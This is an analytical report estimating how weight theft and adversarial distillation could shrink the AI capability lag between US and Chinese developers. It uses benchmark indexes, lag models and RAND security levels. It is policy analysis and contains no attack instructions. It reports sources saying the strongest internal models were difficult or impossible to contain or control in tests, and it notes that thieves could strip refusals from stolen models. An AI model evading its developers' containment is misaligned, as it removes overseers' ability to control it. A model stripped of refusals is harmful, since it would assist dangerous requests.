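# How weight theft and distillation change estimates of the gap between AI rivals

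## The gap between AI projects and two ways to cross it

At any moment, a few companies have the strongest AI models and everyone else trails them. Governments and researchers track how far behind the others are because AI above a certain level of capability, which this report calls the threshold, could give its holder a decisive or dangerous advantage, for example by automating AI research. The project with the strongest models is the leader, and a project behind it is a follower. The lag is the number of months by which the follower's best model trails the leader's.

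A follower usually narrows its gap with the leader by buying more chips, hiring more researchers and doing longer training runs. It can skip some of that by stealing the leader's trained model (weight theft) or by training its own model on answers that the leader's model produces (distillation). How much either method narrows the gap depends on what the follower gets from it, which in turn depends on how developers make a model.

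### How developers make a frontier model

Developing and running a frontier model, one of the most capable of its day, requires data, compute and algorithmic insights. The data are mostly text, code and images. Compute means the chips and running time needed to train the model and later run it. Algorithmic insights are the methods and know-how for tasks such as designing the network, choosing which data to keep, and preventing failures in training runs that use thousands of chips for weeks.

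The first stage is pre-training. A neural network is in effect an enormous formula full of adjustable numbers, called weights. The developer has the network predict the next fragment of a text, and a training program then shifts the weights slightly so that the prediction would have been better. This is repeated over trillions of fragments. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights, according to *Kimi K3 Reveals How A Giant Frontier AI Model Works*. At one byte per weight, they take up about 2.8 terabytes, which fits on one ordinary hard drive.

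Anyone with a model's weights and enough chips can run it. Developers of open-weight models, including most leading Chinese developers, publish the weights. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep the weights of their best models private and sell access over the internet, so customers can send questions and get answers without having the model itself.

A freshly pre-trained model can continue a text but makes a poor assistant. Developers fix this in post-training, which has two main parts. In supervised fine-tuning, they train the model to imitate good example answers. In reinforcement learning, the model makes its own attempts at a task, such as writing a program that must pass a set of tests, and training rewards the attempts that succeed. Developers use reinforcement learning to produce "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering and which OpenAI introduced in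 September 2024. Reinforcement learning has since become a large part of model development. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* attributes that model to years of investment in pre-training, reinforcement learning and alignment.

### What theft and distillation hand over

A thief who steals a finished model's weights gets everything they contain, including abilities nobody has thought to test, without paying for the pre-training or post-training that produced them. The copy comes without the training data or chips, and it includes little of the know-how the leader will use for its next model. It also won't improve unless the thief can develop it further.

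Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The student's developer sends the teacher many questions and uses the answers as examples for fine-tuning, or has the teacher grade the student's attempts during reinforcement learning. The student acquires the part of the teacher's behaviour that the questions draw out. This happens gradually over weeks or months, and the developer can repeat the process with each new teacher.

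Distillation is an ordinary technique. In *Anthropic, OpenAI, and the New Frontier of Artificial Intelligence in National Security*, a podcast from Stanford University's Freeman Spogli Institute, Sasha Baker of OpenAI said that the company distils its own models into specialised versions and lets customers do some distillation too. The dispute is over adversarial distillation, in which a developer distils a rival's model without permission, usually by getting round the rival's access rules.

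Tarun Chhabra, who heads national security policy at Anthropic, argued on the same programme that distillation keeps a follower behind the frontier and that chips still limit it: "You can steal the recipe, but you still need a kitchen." Anthropic and OpenAI both have a commercial interest in this argument, but the technical point is correct regardless. A student model needs its own pre-trained base, which someone has to pay to train. Someone who steals a model's weights also needs chips, but only enough to run the model.

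### How analysts measure the gap

A single benchmark, meaning a fixed set of test questions or tasks, cannot track the gap for long. Within a year or two the best models answer nearly everything on it, and the scores bunch at the top. The research organisation Epoch AI gets round this by combining many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The method comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which Epoch AI wrote with researchers at Google DeepMind. It gives each model $m$ a capability $C_m$ and each benchmark $b$ a difficulty $D_b$ and a slope $a_b$, and finds the values that best fit all the known results at once:

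$$\text{expected score of } m \text{ on } b = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a_b (C_m - D_b)}}$$

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope determines how fast the score rises as capability increases beyond that point. Since models overlap on many benchmarks, the fit can compare two models that were never tested on the same one. Epoch AI listed 41 component benchmarks in mid-2026.

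Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* uses an arbitrary scale that sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so only differences between models' scores are meaningful. When the index launched, a gain of 5 points corresponded to roughly a doubling of the length of task a model could complete, measured by how long the task takes a human. Scores drift a little as new results come in, so tables from different months rarely agree to the decimal.

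Epoch AI calculates the lag by taking the best Chinese model on each day and finding how long ago the best US model had the same score, treating scores within one point as equal. From 2023 to December 2025, the lag averaged seven months and ranged from four to 14. Every model at the frontier in that period came from the United States.

Epoch AI found that between January and late May 2026, the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by four months on average, or 8 ECI points. Eight points is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart. The four-month estimate is shorter mostly because Epoch AI counted an open model as level with an older closed one unless the closed one was better at the 5% significance level. This rule is generous to open models. If the open model must actually score higher, the lag is six months.

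The gap also widens and narrows over time, which averages hide. The Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a Washington think tank, took a series of readings from Epoch AI's chart for its report *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*. The US lead over China was roughly 26 points in September 2023, 3 in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model, and 9 in November 2025. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) describe the same movement as a cycle in which a leading lab finds something new and jumps ahead, then the others work out what it did and close in. On their own selection of benchmarks, open models needed 8.5 months to match the first reasoning model and between five and six months to match the first models built for long, independent tasks. They conclude that the catch-up time halves with each era, although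 three eras are weak evidence of a trend.

SCSP's later comparison puts Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at 163 and Kimi K3 at 158. Epoch AI, using data from 1 September 2026, puts them at 162.5 and 157.3. It also finds that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since reasoning models arrived, so a five-point gap equals a little over four months of progress. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports higher scores for two newer models, 166 for GPT-6 Astra and 164 for Fable 5.1. GPT-6 Astra would lead Kimi K3 by nearly nine points, but this compares a newer US release with a Chinese model from July, and the next Chinese release could close much of that gap.

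Other assessments use different methods. The U.S. government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek V4 on nine benchmarks, two of them withheld from developers, and *Caisi states open models lag behind the American frontier* gives the results. *Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026) describes a comparison of models by the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) on 70 narrow cyber tests. The pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) placed Kimi K3 on two indexes in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*. The blogger thezvi offered a personal judgement in *On Kimi K3*.

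| Source | Comparison | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| *Caisi states open models lag behind the American frontier* | DeepSeek V4 and leading US models | about 8 |
| Clark, for UK AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro on cyber tests | 4 to 7 (6 to 10 through most of 2025) |
| scaling01 | Kimi K3 on a preliminary ECI score | 4.4 to 5.3 |
| scaling01 | Kimi K3 on the Artificial Analysis index | 1.2 to 1.6 |
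| thezvi | Kimi K3 overall | at least 4, median guess 6 |
| Freeman Spogli Institute, Chhabra of Anthropic | Chinese models and the US frontier | 6 to 9 |
| Freeman Spogli Institute, Baker of OpenAI | Chinese models and the US frontier | about 6 |

Some of this spread depends on which follower the analyst picks. On Epoch AI's September scores, DeepSeek V4-Pro (April 2026) is just below GPT-5 (August 2025), which also gives a gap of about eight months. Kimi K2.6 came out four days before DeepSeek V4-Pro and scored almost two points higher. The choice of test matters more. The Artificial Analysis index, which puts Kimi K3 almost level, gives 58% of its weight to agent tasks and short coding problems, and Chinese developers are strong in both.

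Press reports often give the gap as a percentage. ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) cites Bloomberg Intelligence as finding that the gap fell from 9% in May to 6% in June. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from the Chinese state outlet China Daily, put it at about 3% by October. These figures are hard to use here because, on a test with a maximum score, the percentage shrinks as both sides near the top, whether or not the lag in months changes.

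### What a benchmark lag leaves out

The published lag is a backward lag, the time since the leader was at the follower's current level. Someone worried about a threshold needs the forward lag, the time until the follower reaches the leader's current level, which can be much longer. By scaling01's estimate, Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which went to selected users in April 2026, would score about 161. Kimi K3's preliminary score in July was 155.5, and its backward lag was about five months. Moonshot had been gaining 13.8 points a year, so it would need about five more months to reach 161. It would get there in December, some eight and a half months after Mythos Preview. The trend for Chinese models as a group gave 11 months, with a range of roughly nine to 14.

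A general score also averages a model's abilities, which may differ widely, and a threshold may depend on only one of them. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that Kimi K3 had beaten Fable 5 in tests of front-end coding (building web pages). A week later, UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it well behind at hacking. In a simulated attack on a company network, it reached step 17 of 32 on average, against 28.5 for the strongest US models. On 41 known software flaws, it never achieved the most serious outcome, running its own code on the target, while the strongest models did so on about 20.

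Some evidence suggests that open-weight models do worse on private benchmarks than on public ones, probably because their developers train harder towards the public ones. Epoch AI warns that its estimate of the lag may therefore be too short. High benchmark scores are also only a loose guide to how well a model does useful work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI's offices, and none met the standard for an employee, including the two that top the ECI.

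The index does not measure how many copies of a model its owner can run, or how fast they run. In a real contest these could matter as much as a few points of capability, and scaling01 lists their omission as one reason to think the measured gap is too small. Lags are also measured between release dates, but Cloutier and colleagues note that GPT-4 finished training 218 days before OpenAI released it. A leader that tests its models for months before release will look closer to its followers than it is, and the index may not include models it has trained but not released.

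Finally, a score doesn't show how the developer achieved it. Epoch AI puts GPT-5's training compute at around 6.6 × 10²⁵ operations, a figure it labels speculative, and Kimi K2.5's at 5.8 × 10²⁴. By these figures, Moonshot used about an eleventh of the compute to come within two points of GPT-5 less than six months later. Better methods could explain this, and so could training on a stronger model's answers. SCSP regards distillation as a serious threat but accepts that benchmark data alone cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

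### Why a single event breaks the projection

Despite these faults, an analyst can project a lag that moves with investment. New data centres take years to build and training runs take months, so next year's rate of progress will probably resemble last year's. Epoch AI projects the frontier by fitting a straight line to the record-setting models, refitting it 500 times on resampled data, and adding the scatter of past models around the line. This gives a score of about 170 for the end of 2026, with a 90% interval from 166 to 176. That ten-point range equals almost nine months of progress, so the forecast is loose, but the interval has a clear meaning because it covers surprises of the size that past releases have produced.

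The trend already includes the effect of any adversarial distillation followers have done, because that effect is in their scores. Chhabra estimated that the US lead would be about 18 months without it, compared with the measured six to nine. An analyst who subtracted from the measured lead to account for distillation would be counting it twice. The projection will be wrong, though, if the follower's access to the models it distills from changes.

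Theft does not fit a trend line at all. The follower would reach the leader's level as soon as the copy was running, and earlier scores would give no indication of the date. Suppose, for illustration, that the lag is seven months and there is a 10% chance that a theft within the year cuts it to one. The average is 6.4 months, which matches neither possible outcome. Widening the interval around seven does not help much either, because the extra probability belongs in a separate lump near one. Whoever makes the estimate has to judge the size and position of that lump without help from the trend line.

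A thief would also have good reason to keep the stolen model off public leaderboards, so the published lag could stay at seven months long after the real lag had fallen to one month. Anyone estimating the gap therefore has to ask how far behind the follower is, how much of that distance a single event could remove, how likely that event is, and whether outsiders would notice it.

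## Estimating what stolen weights would give a rival

A theft could cut a seven-month lag to one month almost immediately, but the follower would probably not keep all of that gain. How much it keeps depends on the age of the stolen model and on what the follower can do with it. The latter depends largely on what is missing from the stolen file.

### What the thief has on the first day

The file containing a model's weights is small. Kimi K3 would take up 2.8 terabytes at one byte per weight, but Moonshot AI trained it to run on four-bit weights, according to the company's public description, *Kimi K3*, which halves the size to about 1.4 terabytes. US developers do not publish the sizes of their best models, but scaling01 repeats a rumour that Mythos has 10 trillion weights, which would take up 5 to 10 terabytes at four to eight bits each.

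A thief who can run the stolen file has the whole model on its own chips, where the leader cannot monitor its use or cut off access. Banerjee, in *Why Steal Model Weights?*, notes that the thief can also retrain the model to stop refusing dangerous requests. This makes a stolen copy more useful than a paid account with the same model, sometimes measurably. When Moonshot ran Claude Fable 5 on its in-house coding test, which includes some security tasks, Fable 5 refused one of the 80 tasks and switched to a fallback on 13 others. A thief could remove those interruptions, so a stolen copy might score higher than the public product.

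### What the thief still lacks

To run a stolen model, a thief would need more than the weights. They would also need the model's architecture, which is the sequence of calculations that uses the weights, and serving software, which carries out those calculations quickly across many chips. Kimi K3's architecture, for example, has 93 layers and 896 specialised sub-networks, and uses 16 of those sub-networks at a time. Banerjee thinks a thief could work out the architecture from the weights.

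*How useful could stolen AI model weights be*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, is less certain. One contributor guessed that a thief with nothing but labelled tables of numbers would need anywhere from many person-months to millions of person-years, depending on how many new ideas the design contains. The contributor noted that Google's Gemma took a fair amount of work to get running properly, even with a paper and a faulty implementation to follow. The top of that range would amount to reinventing the algorithms and is probably irrelevant. The same contributor expected anyone able to take the weights to get important parts of the code too. With that code, a few weeks to a few months seems a reasonable guess.

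A thief may also not know smaller conventions for using the model. Moonshot trained Kimi K3 with its reasoning from earlier turns in context, and tells users to send that reasoning back in full. Without the manual, a thief would have to discover this by trial and error, and the model would perform worse until then.

The tools around the model are easier to replace. A model working as an agent needs a harness, the software that lets it read files and run programs. On the coding benchmark DeepSWE, Kimi K3 scored 67.5 in Moonshot's own harness and 67.3 in a public one. On Moonshot's in-house coding test, it scored 73.7 in Anthropic's harness and 72.9 in Moonshot's. These differences are small, and a thief that already builds AI agents would have a workable harness of its own.

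Above all, stolen weights would not give a rival the means to build the next model. Banerjee expects them to reveal few research secrets, unless the developer trained the model on its own internal documents, in which case the thief could ask the model about them. Those secrets matter because AI companies spend most of their compute on experiments, and even followers such as MiniMax and Zhipu AI spend much more on experiments than on final training runs (Epoch AI, *Keeping up with the GPTs*, 2026). The weights reflect the results of the leader's experiments, but the thief would not learn which ideas failed or why the successful ones worked. It would also lack the training data and the reinforcement learning tasks. A rival that also stole the methods would start from a much better position.

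A thief with only the weights could still improve the model by running more reinforcement learning on it, or use it to generate training data for a new model. The thief's models will probably improve more slowly than the leader's, though.

Getting all this in place takes time. This conversion time, from obtaining a stolen model to using it to full effect, reduces the thief's gain because the leader keeps working. A model that was two weeks old when stolen and took two weeks to set up is effectively a month old when the thief starts to use it. If setup took three months, the model would be three and a half months old, and a thief that had been seven months behind would have lost nearly half of its gain.

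### How many copies the thief can run

Noqta (2026) reports that Kimi K3 needs about 1.4 terabytes of fast chip memory, not counting working space, and that Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI chips for production use. The model uses only 104 billion of its weights for each fragment of text, which reduces the computation required, but the chips have to hold all 2.8 trillion.

Any government and many companies could obtain 64 chips, enough for one installation of the model. The leader's advantage is in how many installations it can run. Suppose the leader can spare 640,000 chips to run its model and the thief can spare 64,000. At 64 chips per installation, the leader can run 10,000 installations and the thief 1,000. Each installation works on many tasks at once, but this multiplies both totals by the same number, so a thief with a tenth of the compute can run about a tenth as many copies.

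A tenth is a realistic figure for some companies. Epoch AI found that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. A chip count could also overstate the thief's capacity. scaling01 notes that older Nvidia chips have lower throughput than the latest ones, so a thief that depends on them would run fewer copies per chip, and each copy would work more slowly.

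How much the number of copies matters depends on the use. Finding software flaws takes relatively few copies, because an attacker can use a single flaw against every machine that runs the software until someone fixes it. Digital Watch's *Claude Mythos Preview sets new benchmark for AI capability* reports Anthropic's own assessment that AI models can now surpass all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting such flaws. A thief with 1,000 installations of a model like that would search at a tenth of the leader's speed and still find many. Defending with few copies is harder, because the defender has to find and fix the important flaws across all its systems before an attacker gets to them.

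Selling access to the public takes far more chips, and Banerjee argues that a thief would make little money from it. The original developer has more chips and lower costs, and could respond to the theft by releasing its best model.

Automating AI research also takes many copies of the model, which compete for chips with the experiments they design. A leader might use 40% of its chips to run copies and 60% for their experiments. A thief with a tenth as many chips and the same split would have a tenth as many for each use. It could run more copies only by leaving fewer chips for experiments.

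### How quickly the advantage fades

The thief gets the model as it was on the day of the theft, and the leader moves on. Let $a$ be the age of this snapshot in months when the thief starts using it, meaning how long ago the leader was at that level. Let $f$ be the follower's later pace as a share of the leader's, and $L$ the lag that the follower would have had anyway. After $t$ months the leader has made another $t$ months of progress and the follower has made $ft$, so the distance between them is

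$$\text{lag after } t \text{ months} = \min\bigl(L,\; a + (1-f)\,t\bigr)$$

The minimum is there because the follower can always go back to its own models once they are better than anything it has built on the stolen one.

If a follower seven months behind steals a model and has it running when the model is a month old, then $a = 1$ and the lag falls to one month. If the follower then progresses at half the leader's pace, $f = 0.5$ and the lag grows by half a month every month. It reaches four months after half a year and returns to seven after a full year, when the theft no longer makes any difference to it. The lag averages four months over that year instead of seven.

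This estimate assumes that the follower slows down after getting a better model, because it can then rely less on imitation. Before the theft, it kept a steady lag by progressing as fast as the leader, which it could do because following is easier than leading. The leader's releases show which directions are worth pursuing, as scaling01 notes, and the follower can copy the leader's methods or train on its outputs. A thief only one month behind has much less to copy. It has to find more of the next steps itself, with fewer chips and without the leader's methods, until the lag has grown enough for imitation to work again.

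The result is very sensitive to $f$:

| Follower's later pace ($f$) | Lag after 6 months | Lag after 12 months | Months until the lag is back at seven |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (never improves the copy) | 7 | 7 | 6 |
| 0.1 | 6.4 | 7 | 6.7 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 7 | 12 |
| 0.625 | 3.3 | 5.5 | 16 |
| 0.75 | 2.5 | 4 | 24 |
| 1 (keeps up with the leader) | 1 | 1 | never |

If progress were proportional to compute, a thief with a tenth of the leader's compute would have $f = 0.1$ and would lose the gain in less than seven months. Using $f = 0.5$ for such a thief assumes that a tenfold cut in compute only halves the pace of progress. Research usually has diminishing returns, so the true figure is probably above 0.1, but 0.5 is a guess.

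Repeated thefts change the estimated gap more than any plausible adjustment to $f$. If the follower in the example could take a fresh copy every six months, its lag would vary between one month and four and never return to seven. Dean (2025), in *Security Forecast*, a supplement to the fictional scenario *AI 2027*, doubts that repeated theft would be so easy. In that forecast, the US government learns of a theft within a month and helps the company tighten its security.

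### When the copy speeds up research or the leader stops

Leading developers already use their models to do AI research, so a thief could use a stolen copy for the same purpose. The scenario *AI 2027* (2025), by the AI Futures Project, uses an "AI R&D progress multiplier" to measure this benefit. A multiplier of 1.5 means that a company makes as much progress on algorithms in one week with AI as it would in 1.5 weeks without it. In the scenario, the leading company reaches this level in early 2026, and a rival that stole the model could speed up its own research by nearly 50%.

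The multiplier applies only to better algorithms, which the scenario counts as about half of AI progress. The rest comes from things the copy cannot provide, mainly more compute. A multiplier of 1.5 raises the overall pace by a factor of 1.25. If the thief's pace $f$ would be 0.5 without this help, it rises to 0.625, and the lag takes 16 months instead of 12 to return to seven months. A multiplier of 2 would raise $f$ to 0.75 and the time to 24 months.

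The real figure in mid-2026 was probably below 2. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic described its research as significantly faster because of AI but not yet twice as fast. When it released Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic judged that the model was well below its human researchers and engineers, and that the model's effect on the speed of research was in line with the existing trend. A thief with a tenth as many copies would get a smaller boost than Anthropic does, so if the starting value of 0.5 is right, 16 months looks more accurate than 24.

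Banerjee thinks that stealing a much stronger model, with a multiplier of 5, would make it far easier for a lagging country to leapfrog the leader. The same arithmetic would triple the thief's overall pace, but it would be a mistake to raise $f$ from 0.5 to 1.5 and conclude that the thief would be in front after two months. The leader is running the same model, and $f$ measures the thief's pace against the leader's accelerated pace. If two projects differed only in access to this model, the one with it would progress three times as fast, and theft would make their rates equal. To get $f$ above 1, the thief would need more chips or better researchers than the leader, or would have to be more willing to hand its research over to AI.

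Stealing a strong research model is also valuable because the follower would otherwise fall further behind. Suppose the leader has been using such a model for some time, and the follower, seven months behind, can progress at only a third of the leader's pace without one. Its lag would grow to 15 months within a year. If it stole a month-old copy and progressed at half the leader's pace, it would be seven months behind at the end of the year, eight months less than without the theft. In the first example, the theft no longer made any difference by then.

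This gives a thief who expects only one chance a reason to wait. In *AI 2027*, Chinese leaders can steal a model that gives a modest boost to research, or wait for a better one and risk the company improving its security first. They wait, and steal a model that triples the pace of algorithmic progress. A follower may therefore be able to steal a model even if an analyst sees no sign of theft while models are only moderately useful.

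A pause by the leader also helps the thief. If the leader pauses for $p$ months right after the theft, the thief ends up $a - fp$ behind, measured in months of the leader's normal progress. With $a = 1$ and $f = 0.5$, a two-month pause lets the thief catch up, and a four-month pause puts it a month ahead. Without the theft, a follower that had been keeping pace seven months behind would still be five months behind after a two-month pause. A leader that thinks it has seven months for safety work may therefore have very little without knowing it.

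Slowing a model's release need not change the lag between the two projects' best models. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was slowing the release of its Astra model because of possible critical cybersecurity risks. The company could keep using the model and training its successor in the meantime. However, a thief who took the model would have it for longer before the public did.

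### Why internal models are the main target

An internal model is one that a developer has trained and uses but has not released. It is usually the newest snapshot available, and the published lag does not account for it.

Mythos Preview gives an idea of the interval between a company's staff getting a model and the public getting a comparable one. According to scaling01, Anthropic's employees had access to it from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it. The public got a comparable model, Fable 5, in early June, about three and a half months after employees got Mythos Preview. The version employees used in February may have differed from the one Anthropic announced, so the true interval could be somewhat shorter.

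In the example, the follower is seven months behind the leader's released models. If the leader's internal models are three and a half months ahead of its released ones, the follower is ten and a half months behind the internal models, assuming it holds nothing back itself. Stealing a month-old internal model would then remove nine and a half months of lag instead of six. If the thief progressed at half the leader's pace, it would lose that gain in 19 months.

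During the first five of those months, the thief would also have a better model than anyone could buy. The leader's public models trail its internal ones by three and a half months, and the thief would be less far behind the internal models than that until month five. If the thief kept the stolen model hidden, its own released models could still trail the public frontier by seven months.

Some internal models are never released. In August 2026, Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) described a model stronger than Mythos 5 that Anthropic had no plans to release. Its staff were using the model heavily for coding, agent work and producing data. According to the company figures reviewed in thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Model 2 was 1.5 points ahead of Mythos 5 on Anthropic's version of the capabilities index, or about a month of progress.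 On a test of how well a model can stand in for Anthropic's own researchers, it scored 62.8% against 50.3% for Mythos 5. thezvi suspects that Anthropic built it for internal work and did not bother with general skills. If so, the general index understates its value to a thief, who would want it for the same research.

The difference may have grown since then. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), a November report for Axios, drew on more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates, who said both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. An Anthropic mathematician had used one to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem more than 150 years old. The sources did not say how many months ahead the unreleased models were, and a success in mathematics is hard to translate into a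 general score. Still, the report is good evidence against assuming that the best internal models in late 2026 were only a few weeks ahead of the public ones.

Mills also reports that some of the companies' staff and some outside researchers favour keeping future frontier models inside the companies permanently. If that happened, analysts could infer even less from the best public models about what there is to steal. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and that the company had delayed pre-training for a recent model to allow for more security.

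In the same report, Mills's sources said that the strongest models had been difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. A thief would have the same problem, and would know less than the developer about how the model was trained and what had gone wrong. It might need a longer conversion time to use such a model safely, or it might skip the precautions. Skipping them would keep the lag short but make the outcome more dangerous for everyone.

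In 2025, before most of this evidence existed, Covino and Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) argued for protecting internal models in The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*. They argue partly that a model built to automate research or produce training data could help a thief make its own next generation of models. They also warn that Chinese hackers who target these models could learn more about US capabilities than US officials know, and they want the government to find out what models the companies have, including those they never intend to release.

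Keeping a model secret adds to a rival's incentive to steal it. Lohn (2026), in *Andrew Lohn Testimony*, told a US congressional commission in April that China could not try Mythos and would have to steal it to learn what it could do. A rival can test a released model by opening an account. Lohn added that the companies hold a backlog of thousands of newly discovered software flaws, so a break-in could benefit the thief even before it ran the model.

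### Whether a shortage of chips blunts the gain

In its analysis of followers, which covers copying and distillation, Epoch AI concludes that compute is the biggest factor in which companies can compete at the frontier, and that efficiency gains probably cannot make up for having a tenth as much. It also expects companies with more chips to run more of the best AIs on their own research, which could widen the gap in capability even if the gap in compute stayed the same. This last point applies equally to theft, because a thief would have AI researchers as good as the leader's but perhaps a tenth as many.

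Covino and Delaney think a thief could get round much of this by distilling the stolen model into smaller ones that need fewer chips, as DeepSeek did with its own R1. Epoch AI has figures for R1 and a 7-billion-weight model trained on its answers. R1 uses 37 billion weights for each fragment of text, so the smaller model should need roughly a fifth of the computing. It scored 92.8% on a mathematics benchmark, against R1's 97.3%, but only 49.1% on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, against R1's 71.5%. A thief could therefore run several times as many copies for narrow work, but they would have less broad ability. The leader would still be able to run more copies, because it can shrink its own model in the same way.

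A better argument against relying on chips is that a state can pool them. Just Security, an online law and policy journal, cites a Federal Reserve analysis from October 2025 that gives the United States about 74% of the world's high-end AI compute and China 14%. The US total is about five times China's, but it is spread over several competing companies and their customers. If the leading company had a fifth of the US total, it would hold about 15% of the world's compute, roughly as much as all of China. No government could put every chip in the country on one project. In *AI 2027*, China has 12% of the world's compute and gets almost half of that into a single national effort. On the Federal Reserve's figures, half of China's chips would be 7% of the world's compute, which would give the thief almost half the leader's compute instead of a tenth.

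An analyst should compare the chips that each side could actually devote to the model, and compare those chips with the number the feared use requires. A follower with a few thousand chips has enough to find software flaws or help design a weapon, so limited compute hardly reduces the value of the theft for those uses. Compute matters a great deal for automating research, so an analyst should use a low $f$ for that use unless there are signs that the follower is pooling its compute.

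Compute also affects the size of the lead that theft could erase. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that a tenfold compute advantage equals one to two years of progress, and adds that most of one country's advances quickly spread to the other or are stolen. This would help explain why the measured lag is only about seven months. Anthropic, which has an interest in the policy, argues that tighter controls on chips and distillation could secure a US lead of 12 to 24 months.

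A longer lead would make theft more attractive. If the lag were 18 months, stealing a month-old model would cut it by 17 months instead of six, and a follower moving at half the leader's pace would take 34 months to lose that gain. Tighter chip controls would presumably also slow the follower. At a quarter of the leader's pace, the gain would last about 23 months, still nearly twice as long as in the original example.

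## Estimating the chance that weights are stolen

An estimate of the gap needs to weight the gain from a theft by the probability that one happens in each year ahead. There are too few known cases to calculate a rate. Analysts know more about how well developers guard their models and how much effort a state could put into stealing one. The RAND Corporation, a US research organisation, has published a scale for comparing the two.

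### RAND's scale of attackers and defences

In *Securing AI Model Weights*, RAND (2024) divides attacks into five classes by the people, time and money behind a single operation. Each class has a matching security level, from SL1 to SL5, at which a company should be able to stop attacks of that class and below.

| Class of attack | Rough resources | Matching level |
|---|---|---|
| Amateur | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | SL1 |
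| Professional but opportunistic | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | SL2 |
| Criminal syndicate or insider | Ten experienced people, several months, up to $1 million | SL3 |
| Standard operation by a leading state agency | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million | SL4 |
| Top-priority operation by one of the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion | SL5 |

The attacker classes are points on a continuum, so a real attacker may fall between two of them. A company at SL4 would probably stop a standard state operation, but it is only plausible that a company at SL5 would stop a top-priority one.

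RAND's team listed 38 routes for stealing a model's weights and asked experts how feasible each route would be for each class of attacker. The team interviewed 32 people, including 14 from frontier AI companies and six government specialists in information security. It included a route if it had worked in a real attack, if most of the experts who commented on it thought it new but likely, or if several experts vouched for cases that are not public. Most experts scored only a minority of the routes, and the published scores are rounded averages. The scores are therefore informed judgements about what should work, and nobody has checked them against a large number of real break-ins.

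RAND assumes that a frontier model's files run to terabytes, so a company has a fair chance of noticing someone copy them. But it also assumes that customers expect to reach the model online at any time, which limits how far the company can isolate it. A model that only staff use is easier to isolate, although it is also the one a thief would most want.

A security level alone does not give the probability of theft, because it leaves out how often anyone attacks. A company at SL3 that no state ever targets is less likely to lose its weights than a company at SL4 that several states attack every year.

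### Where the leading developers stand

On 5 December 2026, news outlets reported that security assessments had placed OpenAI and Anthropic below Level 3 (SL3). The original Financial Times article, published the day before, made a slightly weaker claim. According to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*, two people familiar with the matter told the Financial Times that both companies were at or just below SL3. The summary of Mehta (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, uses "below", but the article itself uses "at or below". Brianna Rosen, who used to work for the US National Security Council and has examined both companies' security, made the firmest statement, telling the Financial Times that neither was fully at SL3.

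Anthropic disputed the article's description of the assessments and said RAND had carried them out without access to Anthropic's internal systems, Faisal reports. Neither company immediately answered Reuters, which could not confirm the story. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) quotes a general statement OpenAI had given the Financial Times in November, which said it takes protecting its technology, data and people seriously "and as a matter of national importance".

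Anthropic's objection is reasonable, since outsiders can easily miss a defence, but its own documents suggest much the same security level. In May 2025 Anthropic introduced a security standard called ASL-3, with measures to protect weights against non-state attackers. That month it amended a footnote so that the standard no longer covered sophisticated insiders or insiders working for a state. Previously, the standard had excluded only "highly sophisticated" insiders working for a state. RAND's SL3 is meant to stop insiders, so this exclusion may partly explain why the company falls just below that level.

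*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security practitioner's commentary, discusses the passage on weights in the company's report. Anthropic aims its protections at criminals, hacktivists and corporate spies. The protections are not designed to stop states that use chains of previously unknown software flaws, and Anthropic says that no frontier developer, itself included, can protect weights against them. It lists ten controls, including limits on outgoing data and a rule that two people must approve access to weights. It redacts caveats on six of the ten without identifying which six, so an outsider cannot tell how well the controls work.

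The argument over SL3 matters little for estimating the risk of theft by a state, because a company exactly at SL3 and one slightly below it are both exposed to a standard state operation, let alone a top-priority one. The difference matters more for the risk from criminals and insiders. None of this evidence covers Google, so an analyst would have to judge its security separately.

### The years before SL5

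Better security is coming, but slowly. A first version of an SL5 standard came out in 2026 with 43 controls. It focuses on work that companies must plan years ahead, such as constructing facilities, buying hardware and building up security teams, because they cannot do this work quickly when the need becomes urgent. Some requirements approximate capabilities that only governments have now, and companies may need government help to meet them.

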